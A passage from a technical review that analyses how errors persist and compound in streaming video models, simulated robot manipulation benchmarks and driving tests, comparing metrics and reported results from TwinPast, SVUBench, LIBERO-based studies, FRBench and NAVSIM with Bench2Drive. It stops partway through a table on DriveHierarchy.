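The human scores matter because people also forget things when they can watch only once and don't know what the question will be. The best streaming system scores 16 points lower than people do under those conditions. With the whole video available, the best model scores slightly higher than two people working together who can replay it. The two versions of Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash differ mostly in $D$, with the real-time version more often giving the same answer for both pasts.

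Yang and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on the relevant events by covering part of the picture with grey rectangles in half of the pairs. Covering the decisive object or action cut Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash's PairAcc from 82.9% to 12.0%. Covering an area of the same size elsewhere in the picture left it at 81.7%.

Systems sometimes gave the same answer for both pasts because they misused evidence they still had, not because they had forgotten it. OneStreamer keeps a written memory, which in one case listed a spray bottle going into a box between seconds 2 and 7 and a hairbrush between seconds 7 and 10, but when asked which had gone in first, it chose the hairbrush. ReKV, which retrieves stored frames, had frames of an oven door from both the start and the end of a shot. When asked about the door's state at the end, it gave the state at the start for both videos of the pair.

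TwinPast can't show whether an earlier answer causes a later one, because the model answers only one question per video and each video is a separate run. If a false caption that OneStreamer wrote earlier in the run made its final answer wrong, that would count as propagation, but PairAcc would drop by the same amount if the caption were missing.

### Models that decide when to speak

Chatterjee and colleagues designed SPOT-Bench to score everything a model outputs during a video. The user makes a request in advance, such as a reminder to turn off the air conditioning when leaving the room. The model then has to decide once per second whether to respond. The 940 videos often contain several requests, some active at once, and one request can call for several responses.

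Each expected response has a time slot, whose length depends on how closely human annotators agreed about the right moment. A correct response inside the slot earns full credit. Responses just outside it earn partial credit, and late ones lose more than early ones. Unneeded responses lower precision, and empty slots lower recall. The overall score, Timeliness-F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

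In one common failure, which the paper calls response echoing, Qwen2.5-VL detects an event and then keeps reporting it second after second. Giving the model 16 frames at a time instead of one raised its score for detecting events at the right time from 11.1 to 14.6 but lowered its Timeliness-F1 from 3.9 to 3.5, because the event stayed in the model's input for longer. The experimenters prompted the model separately at each frame and it kept nothing between calls, so it couldn't have been copying its earlier reports. It repeated the report because the same old frames were still in its input.

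The proposed remedy, Ctrl-SPOT, adds each of the model's responses to its context, with the time and the request it belongs to, so that the model can tell it has already reported an event. Ctrl-SPOT also stores older frames and writes summaries when no request is active. Together, these changes raised Qwen2.5-VL's Timeliness-F1 to 10.2 without retraining. A record of earlier outputs can therefore prevent errors as well as spread them. But if the first report was a false alarm, the record might lead the model to stay silent when the event really happens. Planting a false alarm in the record would test this.

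Training a model to stay silent has a similar drawback. MMDuet2, which was trained this way, gave fewer unwanted responses than models that weren't, but missed more of the events it should have reported. Timeliness-F1 pools all the slots in a video, so ten misses in a row after one bad report lower the score as much as ten scattered misses.

*VSAS-Bench* deals with two other problems of continuous operation: answers that are out of date when they arrive, and answers that are inconsistent with one another. For example, "The pot is empty" may have been true when the model began its answer and false when it finished. Storing that answer under the later time can start a chain of errors, although the delay itself isn't propagation. A benchmark that rewards consistency without checking accuracy would favour persistent errors, because a model that reports a full pot for a whole minute while the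 pot is empty is perfectly consistent.

### SVUBench and the record of past events

*SVUBench* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the conditions in which an answer could affect later ones. It has 12,131 questions and 62,881 points at which a model should answer. The tasks include tracking an object's colour or position, counting events, predicting the next action and summarising the video. Every second, models that can't process a stream natively receive the frames so far, the question and all their own earlier responses. Models built to speak unprompted keep history using their own mechanisms.

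In Basic mode, the model gets its task at the start of the video and must report each relevant event. In Trajectory mode, it gets the task partway through. Its first report must include a "Historical Trace", a list of the relevant events so far with their times, including those from before it got the task. Each later report must include the current answer and the "Last Evidence", the most recent earlier event and its time.

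The response score depends on what the model reports, when it reports it and how often. If $a$ is the moment when there is enough evidence to answer, a report at time $t$ within the allowed window has a time value of

$$T(t) = 10^{-(t-a)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is roughly the length of the event. A delay of $\tau$ therefore costs nine tenths of the credit, although the first chance to respond within a window is free of any penalty. With $N$ events, $M$ reports and credit $U_i$ for event $i$, the score for a run is

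$$S = 100 \times \frac{2\sum_i U_i}{N+M}$$

A model that reports ten events correctly and promptly, once each, scores 100. If it spoke every second for 100 seconds and was right every time, it would score only 18. This is why DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 8.1 in Basic mode but 63.0 when Liang and colleagues removed the penalties for timing and repetition. MOSS-VL-Realtime had the highest Basic mode score, 14.6.

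The score takes corrections into account, but it can give the same credit to a model that corrects a wrong answer as to one that abandons a right answer. When a model reports more than once in a window, each report earns credit only for the time value lost before the next report. Suppose a model first answers when the time value is 1 and changes its answer when the value has fallen to 0.5. It earns 0.5 whether it changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

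In Trajectory mode, a correct current answer with no usable history earns half the credit, and a wrong current answer earns nothing, however good the history. Liang and colleagues found error rates of 87.8% to 93.8% in the historical fields of the models built to speak unprompted. These rates don't measure how often the models misremembered, because they also include failures to follow the required format. In the OneStreamer examples, the fields were often missing altogether, and a model that omits its history may or may not have an accurate record of it.

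One of these examples looks more like an error that persists. OneStreamer has to count how often a person places a small object above a table. The table compares its reports when the question came at the start and when it came at 9.3 seconds, after the first object:

| Event | Right count | Asked at the start | Asked at 9.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First object | 1 | 1 | – |
| Second object | 2 | 2 | 1 |
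| Third object | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Fourth object | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Fifth object | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| No new object | 5 | 6 | 5 |

When the question came late, the count was one too low in four consecutive reports. The model may have kept adding one to its first wrong number, as in Serval's experiment with the altered counter. It may instead have repeated the same misunderstanding each time, counting only the objects placed since the question. Changing its first report from 1 to 2 and checking whether its next report is 3 would distinguish the two explanations.

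In the last row, the model counted an object that wasn't there, and this second error cancelled the first. Its final answer was right, so any recovery rate based only on final answers would wrongly count this as a recovery.

### Why scores fall on longer videos

SVUBench also has 259 long samples in four tiers, from 5–10 minutes (L1) to more than half an hour (L4). All four models tested did much worse on the longest:

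| Model | Basic, L1 | Basic, L4 | Trajectory, L1 | Trajectory, L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-VL-Realtime | 19.6 | 7.3 | 11.5 | 3.6 |
| OneStreamer | 14.1 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| JoyAI-VL-Interaction | 11.5 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| VideoChat3 | 14.1 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 2.3 |

Error propagation would produce a decline like this, but so would at least two other causes. The evidence may drop out of the models' memory or become harder to find in it. The questions may also be harder, since each tier uses different videos and Liang and colleagues note that the longer ones have denser events.

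Counting shows how propagation could contribute. The long samples have about 30 events each on average. Suppose a model detects each event with 95% probability throughout the video and never corrects for a miss, so every running total after the first miss is wrong. On average, 86% of its running totals would be right in a video with 5 events, but only 50% in a video with 30, even though its detection rate is the same. The *Continuous Perception Benchmark* also depends on counts that build up over time, and a wrong total at the end of a video could come from one early error or several late ones. Scoring each increase separately from the total, as Sinha and colleagues did with their running sum, would distinguish between these cases.

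Yang and colleagues separated forgetting from harder questions by lengthening their videos artificially. They inserted the same stretch of plain grey texture into both videos of each pair, after the decisive events, and left the questions alone. These are the PairAcc scores:

| System | Nothing inserted | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 46.3% | 42.9% | 14.9% | 9.1% |
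| StreamForest | 35.1% | 33.1% | 29.7% | 21.7% |
| ReKV | 27.4% | 24.3% | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| OneStreamer | 26.3% | 18.6% | 20.6% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, every sampled frame in context | 43.7% | 44.3% | 42.6% | 41.1% |

The decline must come from how the systems store and retrieve the past, because the questions are the same in every column and there are no earlier answers whose errors could carry forward. The last row supports this, since a small model that kept every sampled frame lost less than 3 points. MiniCPM-o's collapse is partly due to the ten extra minutes exceeding its configured input length. Grey texture is also easier to handle than real footage, which would fill the memory with other people and objects that the model could confuse with the right ones.

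Isolating propagation requires keeping the video and the questions fixed and changing only the earlier answers. *FOLIO* reports a similar-sounding experiment, in which removing the earlier queries lowered accuracy only from 54.8% to 54.0%. This small drop might suggest that a model's past exchanges hardly matter.

But removing all the earlier queries does not isolate the effect of earlier wrong answers, because it removes the right answers too. Right answers may help and wrong ones may hurt, so the two effects can largely cancel. If a right earlier answer raised accuracy by 10 points, a wrong one lowered it by 10, and the two were equally common, removing the history would leave average accuracy unchanged. The net change in GPT-4V's accuracy after the planted descriptions also masked opposite effects.

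All of these benchmarks use images alone or as the main input. TwinPast's videos are silent, and SPOT-Bench and SVUBench leave sound to future work. There appears to be no benchmark that requires a model to keep revising an answer, with its earlier answers in context, as lidar, radar or joint readings stream in. It is therefore unknown how often a model corrects a false note when a second sensor contradicts it.

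## Simulated robots whose runs are disturbed and resumed

In simulation, unlike in recorded video, a robot's actions affect what it observes next. The experimenter can also save a run partway through and continue it in several ways from exactly the same moment, which is impossible in a real kitchen.

Several experiments below use LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks for one robot arm. Its LIBERO-Long suite has longer tasks, such as putting a mug in a cabinet and then a bowl on a plate.

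### Long tasks without a disturbance

OpenVLA, an openly available VLA, completes 91.2% of runs on a LIBERO suite whose tasks average 2.3 subgoals, according to Zeng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *HELM*. On LIBERO-Long, where they put the average at 5.8 subgoals, it completes 58.4%. If every subgoal had the same independent chance of success, the first figure would put that chance at $0.912^{1/2.3} \approx 0.961$, and the second should then be

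$$0.961^{5.8} \approx 0.79$$

The real figure is about 21 points lower. To produce it, each subgoal would have to fail 8.9% of the time instead of 3.9%.

Errors that make later errors more likely would produce a gap like this, but so would harder subgoals. The two suites contain different tasks, so a step in a long task may not be as easy as a step in a short one. The numbers are also a little uncertain, since the paper's results for the ten long tasks average 5.5 subgoals and 56.8%, which would make the gap slightly wider.

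The LIBERO-Long results can be analyzed without comparing suites. OpenVLA completed 74.2% of the subgoals there. With a task success rate of 58.4%, it would have completed about 91% of subgoals if failing one had not affected the others, and about 74% if the first failure had always ended the run. The data therefore fit a robot that rarely gets past a failed subgoal, like the two-state chain with $r = 0$. This may be partly because some subgoals depend on others, since a robot that never picked up the mug can't put it in the cabinet.

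### How the long runs fail

Two annotators checked all 83 failures from 200 OpenVLA runs on LIBERO-Long for three problems. In a memory gap, the robot acts inconsistently with a step it has already completed because that step has dropped out of its history. In one run, OpenVLA put a mug in the cabinet at step 12 and tried to put it there again at step 52, when its history reached back only eight steps. In a verification gap, the robot attempts an action that can't work, such as grasping at something out of reach, because nothing checks the action first. In a recovery gap, the robot fails at something, carries on regardless and fails again within ten steps.

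Zeng and colleagues report memory gaps in 41% of the failures, verification gaps in 33% and recovery gaps in 26%, with two or more problems in 18%. If every failure had at least one label and 18% had more, the first three shares would add up to at least 118%, but they add up to 100%. Either some failures have no label or the percentages are shares of all labels.

Only the recovery gap resembles error propagation, because a memory gap can begin with a success that the model has forgotten. But the recovery gap is defined by the order of events, so two failures caused by the same awkwardly placed object would also count.

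Extending the model's history from 8 steps to 64 raised its success rate only slightly, from 58.4% to 65.1%. Telling the model which subgoals it had completed raised the rate to 72.4%, so about 28% of runs still failed even when the model had a perfect record of its progress.

HELM, the proposed remedy, adds three parts to an unchanged VLA. It stores key frames from earlier in the run, uses a small network to predict whether the next action will fail, and commands the robot to return to an earlier state when it predicts or detects a failure. Success rose to 81.5%. Removing the predictor lowered success by 8.4 points, while removing only its access to the memory lowered it by 2.3. This suggests that the predictor does not depend critically on the stored frames, although Zeng and colleagues say it does.

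HELM also has the VLA write its own list of subgoals at the start, and this step fails in 4.3% of runs. Giving it the correct list raised success from 81.5% to 84.2%, so bad plans account for 2.7 percentage points, a small part of the remaining failures. This control tests the information route directly because it corrects one intermediate output and leaves the rest of the system unchanged.

Zeng and colleagues also disturbed runs at a random boundary between subgoals, either by moving an object up to 5 cm along each axis or by switching the gripper between open and closed. OpenVLA finished 12.3% of the disturbed runs and HELM finished 54.2%. The right baseline for OpenVLA's 12.3% is the same runs continued from the same boundaries without the disturbance. Its 58.4% on undisturbed runs is not quite comparable, because a run that reaches the boundary has already completed its first subgoals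 and is more likely than average to finish.

### Saving a run and resuming it

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Beyond Patch Removal*. They disturbed the runs with an adversarial patch, a small square in the camera images designed to make the model act wrongly. They tested OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA that predicts actions in chunks of eight. At 20 actions per second, each chunk lasts 0.4 seconds.

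The experimenters let the robot run with the patch and saved the simulator state at the end of a chunk. They then removed the patch and let the same model continue from that state, with clean images and as many steps left as in the comparison runs. A run counted as recovered if the robot completed the task within those steps. In this setup, the model chooses its actions from the current observation alone, so earlier errors can affect it only through the positions of the arm and the objects.

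Four comparison runs went through the same boundary of the same episode:

- In the clean run, nothing disturbed the robot. It shows whether the robot could still finish in the time left.
- In the ordinary-patch run, a patch with random content covered the same part of the images. It shows how much harm comes from hiding part of the view.
- In the matched-error run, the robot had a clean view, but the experimenters added a random error to its actions. The error was as large as the one the adversarial patch had caused at that boundary, and its direction changed each time.
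- The fixed-direction run used errors of the same size but kept one random direction throughout the episode, so that they could not cancel out.

The clock starts when the adversarial patch first has a clear effect, meaning that it changes the model's actions more than an ordinary patch nearly ever does, at two boundaries in a row. These are the shares of LIBERO-Long runs that recovered:

| Disturbance before the restart | At onset | 1 chunk later | 2 chunks later | 5 chunks later |
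|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | 77.9% | 70.7% | 64.9% | 36.2% |
| Random errors, fixed direction | 92.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Random errors, changing direction | 97.4% | 97.3% | 93.2% | 89.9% |
| Ordinary patch | 94.8% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 95.7% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Two seconds after onset, the robot recovered from the adversarial patch in 25 of 69 runs, from random errors of the same size in 62, and from an ordinary patch in 66. On LIBERO-Goal, a second suite, the recovery rate after five chunks was 39.3% with the adversarial patch and 93.3% with either the random errors or the ordinary patch.

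The recovery rates probably cover only runs that would have succeeded without the disturbance. OpenVLA-OFT completed 91% of undisturbed runs overall, so a perfect score in every clean comparison is unlikely unless the tasks it failed were excluded.

The random-error runs are the most relevant to ordinary mistakes. About nine in ten runs were still recoverable after two seconds of substantial random error, so the worst-case theory, in which any small deviation grows exponentially, does not describe this robot. The patch's errors pointed in similar directions from one boundary to the next, with an average cosine similarity of 0.81 (1 would mean identical directions). The fixed-direction errors were even more consistent, yet 87% of those runs could still recover. Wu and colleagues conclude that some other property of the path made the patch so damaging, but they do not identify it. One possibility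 is that the patch's errors depend on the scene, so they can push the arm the wrong way at critical moments. A natural misreading, such as taking an empty pot for a full one, also depends on the scene, so it could be closer to the patch than to random noise.

Every run labeled "unrecoverable" ended because the robot reached its step limit. No object left the workspace. With a higher limit, the robot might have recovered in some of these runs, though slowly.

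The older OpenVLA was more fragile. After five chunks, it recovered in 3.0% of runs with the adversarial patch and 42.4% with the ordinary one. The sample was only 33 runs, but it shows that even an ordinary patch covering part of the view can have lasting effects on a weaker model.

### What a saved state has to contain

The method depends on restoring the run exactly. Wu and colleagues found that an ordinary LIBERO snapshot stores the physical state but leaves out three things.

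The snapshot omits the command held inside the gripper's controller. Without it, the first action after the restart could change by 0.148 on the model's normalized scale. The snapshot also lacks the camera images and joint readings that the robot had at the boundary, so the restarted model may begin from a different observation. It also omits variables that determine where fixtures such as cabinets stand and how the simulator draws them, so two states with identical stored physics could produce images in which some pixels differed by 198 on a scale of 255.

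A difference of that size could change the course of a run even without a disturbance, so the experimenters used a saved run only if it passed a replay test. When they restored the state and changed nothing, the robot had to repeat the original actions exactly, stop at the same step and get the same result.

### A joint that locks and then works again

Wu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the same basic design but a mechanical fault instead of a visual one. In *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*, Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) locked one joint of a simulated arm for a set number of steps, then released it and let the VLA continue with the arm working normally. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the robot completed the task.

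The fault is gone by the time the test begins, so the lower success rate reflects the state the fault left behind. However, a longer lock displaces the arm further, and the decline in success may depend only on that distance. The experiment has no matched controls to test whether a locked joint leads to worse states than random errors of the same size would.

Jo and colleagues also kept faults in place for the whole run. π0.5, a widely used VLA, completed 96.6% of runs across four LIBERO suites with a fault-free arm. With one joint locked, its average success rate fell to 48.4%, but the rate depended heavily on which joint was locked. It was 86.9% with the sixth joint locked and zero with the second, which controls much of the arm's vertical movement.

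A locked joint can make a task physically impossible, so they also tried extra friction, which leaves every position reachable. Multiplying the friction in one joint by 150 reduced the average success rate to 61.4%. These figures don't measure error propagation, because a stiff or locked joint keeps causing new errors, as grease on a lens does.

Two attempted repairs suggest how the errors still build up. One method was told which joint had locked and calculated, at each step, how the others could best produce the requested movement. Its success rate was 46.8%, slightly lower than with no repair. The other, J-PARC, learned from examples in which a teacher steered the hand back towards the path of a healthy run whenever it had strayed by more than 2 cm. It raised success to 55.2%. Correcting each movement separately still let small errors add up, while steering towards the healthy path kept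 the robot in situations that the VLA could handle.

### Failures by rule: FRBench

Locked joints are rare, but the next three benchmarks use failures that working robots often meet, such as a missed grasp or an object that has moved. Each benchmark has a different method for choosing its failures.

*RePO-VLA* (Liufu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) divides each run of its benchmark, FRBench, into three phases. In the nominal phase, the robot works normally. In the error phase, the benchmark overrides the robot's commands at a critical moment. It can close the gripper too early, open it during a lift, shift the grasp point, or turn the hand to the wrong angle. The recovery phase begins only after the benchmark has verified that something went wrong, so a robot whose grasp survived the interference does not get credit for a recovery.

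The main simulated test of RePO-VLA covers ten tasks for two-armed robots. It disturbs runs by holding the gripper open for about a second just as the robot starts to grasp. π0.5, trained only on successful demonstrations, succeeded in 15.0% of the disturbed runs in a standard scene and 15.4% in randomized scenes. RePO-VLA, the same model with additional training on failures and recoveries, succeeded in 37.0% and 43.0%.

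Success rates varied widely between tasks. In the standard scene, π0.5 succeeded 64% of the time at opening a laptop and 58% at pressing a stapler, about as often as it did without interference, perhaps because neither task depends much on a firm grasp. These two tasks accounted for four fifths of its successes. On the other eight, it averaged 3.5%, while RePO-VLA averaged 25%.

Some of this gain may come from better manipulation in general. After only the first stage of its extra training, the model completed 44.6% of undisturbed runs in the standard scene, compared with 27.4% for π0.5. A robot that grasps better on the first attempt will probably also grasp better on the second. The size of the gain is also uncertain. Liufu and colleagues describe 50 runs per task, but all 20 of RePO-VLA's scores in the disturbed test are multiples of 10%. Fifty runs would normally produce some scores such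 as 34% or 62%, so the pattern suggests ten runs per task.

A model that imitates a whole recording of a robot dropping a block and picking it up again may learn to drop the block first. For the first stage of training, Liufu and colleagues therefore cut off the mistake and save the recovery as a separate episode that begins with the block on the table. Unlike DAgger, this doesn't require an expert to label everything the robot does.

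The second stage brings back the complete recordings and labels each moment with a value between 0 and 1. Actions that lead to the mistake get 0, and those that repair it get 1. When the robot is in use, the model always receives the value 1 so that it produces actions that make progress. The model has no separate failure detector.

Its training examples cover only some failures. The simulated data engine made 16,912 attempts to cause an error, and 6,392 of them (38%) passed filtering as verified recoveries. The mistakes in these examples are therefore ones that a planner with full knowledge of the scene could repair, and the test uses a closely related mistake.

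### Failures by observation: FSR-Bench

Failures caused by a rule such as "open the gripper for a second" are easy to repeat but may seldom resemble the way robots fail on their own. In *CARE*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) based the test failures in their benchmark, FSR-Bench, on errors that VLAs had made. They ran several models without a recovery system and measured how far the gripper was from the object when it closed, and how far the object was from its target when the gripper opened. They fitted a probability distribution to these errors for each stage of each task.

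To create a test, the benchmark draws a new error from the distribution, applies it at the corresponding stage and continues the physics simulation. The object may slip, tip over or fall. The robot starts from the resulting state, so it faces a new failure that resembles the observed ones. The benchmark fits sideways, forward, vertical and rotational errors separately, so if real grasps tend to be both too far left and twisted, it will produce that combination too rarely.

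FSR-Bench has 36 scenarios. The 21 easy ones usually need one corrective action, such as a second grasp, while the 15 hard ones need several actions or cooperation between arms. Some hard scenarios contain what the benchmark calls a carry-over error. For example, the first of two shoes faces the wrong way, and the robot then misplaces the second as well. The benchmark sets up this compounding in advance and measures only whether the robot can recover from it.

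The CARE system adds supervision to a VLA. GPT-4.1 splits the task into stages at the start and prepares instructions for likely problems. During the run, a program estimates the positions of the gripper, the object and the target from the camera images, mainly when the gripper opens or closes. If they don't match the plan, it tells the VLA to adjust its position or repeat the stage. In the benchmark, the VLAs with and without CARE had the same corrective training, so the difference between them comes from this supervision:

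| VLA | Easy, alone | Easy, with CARE | Hard, alone | Hard, with CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDT-1B | 21.8% | 25.2% | 2.6% | 6.0% |
| π0-FAST | 24.4% | 32.6% | 4.6% | 10.8% |
| π0 | 38.8% | 57.2% | 15.8% | 21.2% |

The average gain was 7.5 points. More than half of π0's gain on the easy scenarios came from the pot-lifting task, where recovery rose from 30% to 78%. On the hard scenarios, even the best combination failed almost 80% of the time.

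Training also worked better when the errors were based on observation. In a separate test on five ordinary tasks, the experimenters trained CARE on corrections for errors that were either spread evenly over a fixed range or drawn from the observed distribution, keeping the range and the amount of data the same. With π0, the success rate was 44.4% after training on evenly spread errors and 56.6% after training on errors from the observed distribution. A benchmark that spreads its errors evenly may likewise be a poor guide to the failures a robot will cause itself.

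### One accident per run: failure-injected LIBERO

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Familiar Future*, disturb each LIBERO run once, usually around the grasp, by shifting the gripper, moving the object or laying it on its side. They exclude disturbances that make the task impossible, such as an object falling out of reach, so the scores cover only failures that a capable robot could recover from.

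The B2FF method was tested on UD-VLA, a model that first generates a picture of the near future and then chooses actions that lead towards it. After an accident, UD-VLA has to generate this picture from an unfamiliar scene, and a poor picture leads to poor actions. B2FF has the model generate a series of 12 future pictures before the run begins. When something goes wrong, a small network chooses one of these pictures as the goal, and the unchanged VLA acts towards it.

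UD-VLA completed 91.3% of runs that had no accident and 56.3% of runs that had one. B2FF raised the second figure to 74.0%. Here a record from before the failure helps the robot recover, although a false note in memory would keep an error going. On one suite, success also rose from 61.7% to 69.2%, or nine more runs in 120, when the network that chooses the picture saw four earlier observations in addition to the current view and the candidates.

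The three benchmarks use "recovery" in different ways, so their rates can't be ranked against one another:

| Benchmark | Source of the failure | Counts as success | VLA alone | With recovery method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRBench, standard scene | The gripper stays open for a second | Task restored and completed | 15.0% | 37.0% |
| FSR-Bench, easy, π0 | Errors resembling those of real models | The failed step put right | 38.8% | 57.2% |
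| Failure-injected LIBERO | One shift or fall near the grasp | Whole task completed | 56.3% | 74.0% |

A robot can pass an FSR-Bench trial by regaining a stable grasp, even if it would have dropped the object on the way to the shelf. On failure-injected LIBERO, a robot that recovers perfectly but then fails for an unrelated reason gets no credit. Wu and colleagues' matched restarts isolate the effect of the accident, but neither benchmark's VLA-alone figure does.

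### Going back to an earlier state

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues tested how much undoing accumulated damage to the scene would help π0 on three simulated tasks. Whenever the monitor found an error, they restored the simulation to its state at the end of the previous stage and let the robot try again with its normal instructions. This raised average success only from 39.7% to 45.7%, which suggests that accumulated damage did not cause most failures. CARE's corrective instructions and training raised average success to 64.0%.

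Rollback looked much more useful in *HELM*. HELM completed 54.2% of the disturbed runs with rollback and 23.1% without it. A version that planned a way forward from the damaged state completed 38.7%.

The source of the failures may explain the difference. In HELM's disturbed runs, the experimenter moved the object or switched the gripper once. After returning to an earlier state, the robot could try again without that disturbance. In the CARE experiment, the robot had caused the failure itself. Restoring an earlier state returned it to the same scene with the same model, so it may often have repeated the mistake. If so, the cause was in the model, and undoing the physical consequences would do little to remove it. The two systems also differ in other ways, so confirming this would require testing both kinds of failure on one robot.

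Rollback is also limited in practice because a simulator can restore any state, but a real robot can't undo some actions, such as spilling water. HELM's version works only if the robot can physically reverse what it did.

### The cost of responding late

Recovery also depends on how soon it starts. Wu and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT to act properly despite an adversarial patch, then switched to it either one or five chunks after a patch took effect. The patch stayed in view and had not been used in training.

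| Suite | No defence | Switch after 1 chunk | Switch after 5 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long | 7.7% | 47.4% | 20.5% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 21.4% | 88.1% | 39.3% |

The four extra chunks, which last 1.6 seconds, lowered scores by 27 points on one suite and 49 on the other. Two other ways of training on such patches gave similar results, and the delay had a far larger effect than the choice of training method. Each run of the comparison had only 26 to 28 episodes per suite and was repeated with three training seeds.

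Failure-injected LIBERO shows a similar drop. B2FF's success rate was 74.0% when the experimenter told it exactly when the accident happened, but 64.4% when it had to detect the accident from the robot's own joint and gripper readings. This eliminated more than half of its 17.7-point gain. B2FF may have detected failures too late, missed them, or raised false alarms.

A second VLM may be too slow to serve as the detector. CARE's geometric program took 0.24 seconds per check and was right 93.8% of the time. GPT-4.1 took 3.4 seconds to judge the same moments and was right 71.4% of the time. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, most runs disturbed by the adversarial patch were already beyond recovery after two seconds. The robots and failures differ, but a check that takes more than three seconds could easily be correct but too late to use.

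Action chunks lengthen the delay by up to 0.4 seconds for OpenVLA-OFT. If a robot carried out 50 actions at the same speed before its next observation, the added delay could reach 2.5 seconds, which is longer than the five-chunk disturbance. A detector that runs between observations would help only if it could also interrupt the chunk.

In theory, longer chunks are better, but shorter ones let the robot respond to an accident sooner. Wu and colleagues fixed the chunk length at eight actions. Saving a run just after an accident and resuming it with chunks of different lengths would show which effect is larger.

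## Driving tests on recorded logs and in closed loop

Driving offers the most direct comparison of open-loop and closed-loop tests because many driving models have scores on both. In an open-loop test, the model is given one moment at a time from a recording of a human driver and plans where it would drive over the next few seconds. The next frame always comes from the human's path, whatever the model planned, so drift can't build up.

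### A small steering bias

Suppose a model's steering error moves the car 4 cm further left every second. A 4-second plan ends 16 cm from the human driver's path, which is harmless in a lane 3.5 m wide. In a test on a recorded log, every plan starts from the human's path, so the error never exceeds 16 cm, even over an hour of recording. In closed loop, the car continues from wherever the model has steered it, so the error accumulates. A car 1.9 m wide, centred in the lane, has 80 cm to spare on each side, so it reaches the line after 20 seconds and is 2.4 m off course after a minute.

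A second model has the same bias but also steers back, removing a fifth of its current offset every second. If $e_t$ is the offset after $t$ seconds, then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-k)\,e_t + b$$

with $b = 4$ cm and $k = 0.2$. The offset settles at $b/k = 20$ cm and the car stays in its lane. The first model has $k = 0$. Their 4-second plans end 16 cm and 12 cm from the human's path, so a log barely separates them, but after a minute of driving they are 2.2 m apart. The log mostly measures $b$, the new error at each step. Safety on a long drive depends on $k$, which does the same job as the recovery rate in the two-state chain.

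The steering bias affects each frame separately, as grease on a lens would, but the car's offset accumulates over time. The car leaves its lane at second 20 only if it has already drifted for 19 seconds. The drift can also compound if the view from the edge of the lane is unfamiliar and makes the model steer worse.

### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared published scores on two widely used benchmarks. In NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, the model plans 4 seconds of driving from a recorded frame, and a program checks the plan against the recorded traffic. Bench2Drive tests closed-loop driving on 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, where other vehicles react to the model's driving.

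Older open-loop tests measured path error, the distance between the planned path and the human's. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and Bench2Drive's driving score for seven models. A rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). A useful error measure would come close to −1, because less error should mean better driving. The numbers in their table give −0.14, but seven models are too few to distinguish either value from zero. UniAD, the model with the smallest path error, had the second-worst driving score.

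NAVSIM scores a plan on safety and progress instead of its distance from the human's path:

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

$NC$ stands for causing no collision, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ for keeping a safe time to collision, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress along the route. $NC$ and $DAC$ multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that leaves the drivable area scores zero even if it does well on the other measures.

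Bench2Drive's driving score is an average over $n$ routes:

$$DS = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} RC_i \prod_{j} p_j^{(i)}$$

$RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and each $p_j$ is a penalty for one infraction, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes a route but runs a red light and hits a vehicle scores 42 on that route.

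For the eight models with both scores, the rank correlation was 0.90:

| Model | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
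| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The two rankings differ in a few places. DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swap first and second place, and SafeDrive falls from third on NAVSIM to fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive caution, which they say raises NAVSIM scores but lowers Bench2Drive scores through penalties for driving too slowly. But the version of Bench2Drive used for these scores reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt also count against this explanation, because both made less progress than SafeDrive on NAVSIM yet scored higher in closed loop.

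Some of the disagreement may be noise. The same model's driving score varies by about 5 points from run to run, and most published scores come from a single run. The top two models are only 6 points apart. The correlation is also imprecise because it is based on only eight models, with a rough 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.98.

Wang and colleagues propose a "snowball effect" to explain the remaining gap. A car that drives slightly too slowly loses almost nothing in a 4-second plan, but on a long route it misses a green light, waits through the red, falls behind and runs out of time. They present this only as a candidate explanation and did not test it. A test could restart the car just after the missed light, once with the delay and once without it, and compare the infractions that follow. Most of the planners in this comparison are specialised driving networks, not language models, so the results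 don't show how closely the two kinds of test agree for VLMs.

### VLMs that answer questions and then drive

*DriveHierarchy* (2026) tested 15 VLMs in both open and closed loop. The open-loop questions cover three levels: perceiving a single scene, combining information across cameras and time, and reasoning about what will happen next. In the closed-loop test, the same models drive through 100 simulated scenarios and output the vehicle's controls directly.

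| Open-loop skill | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving |
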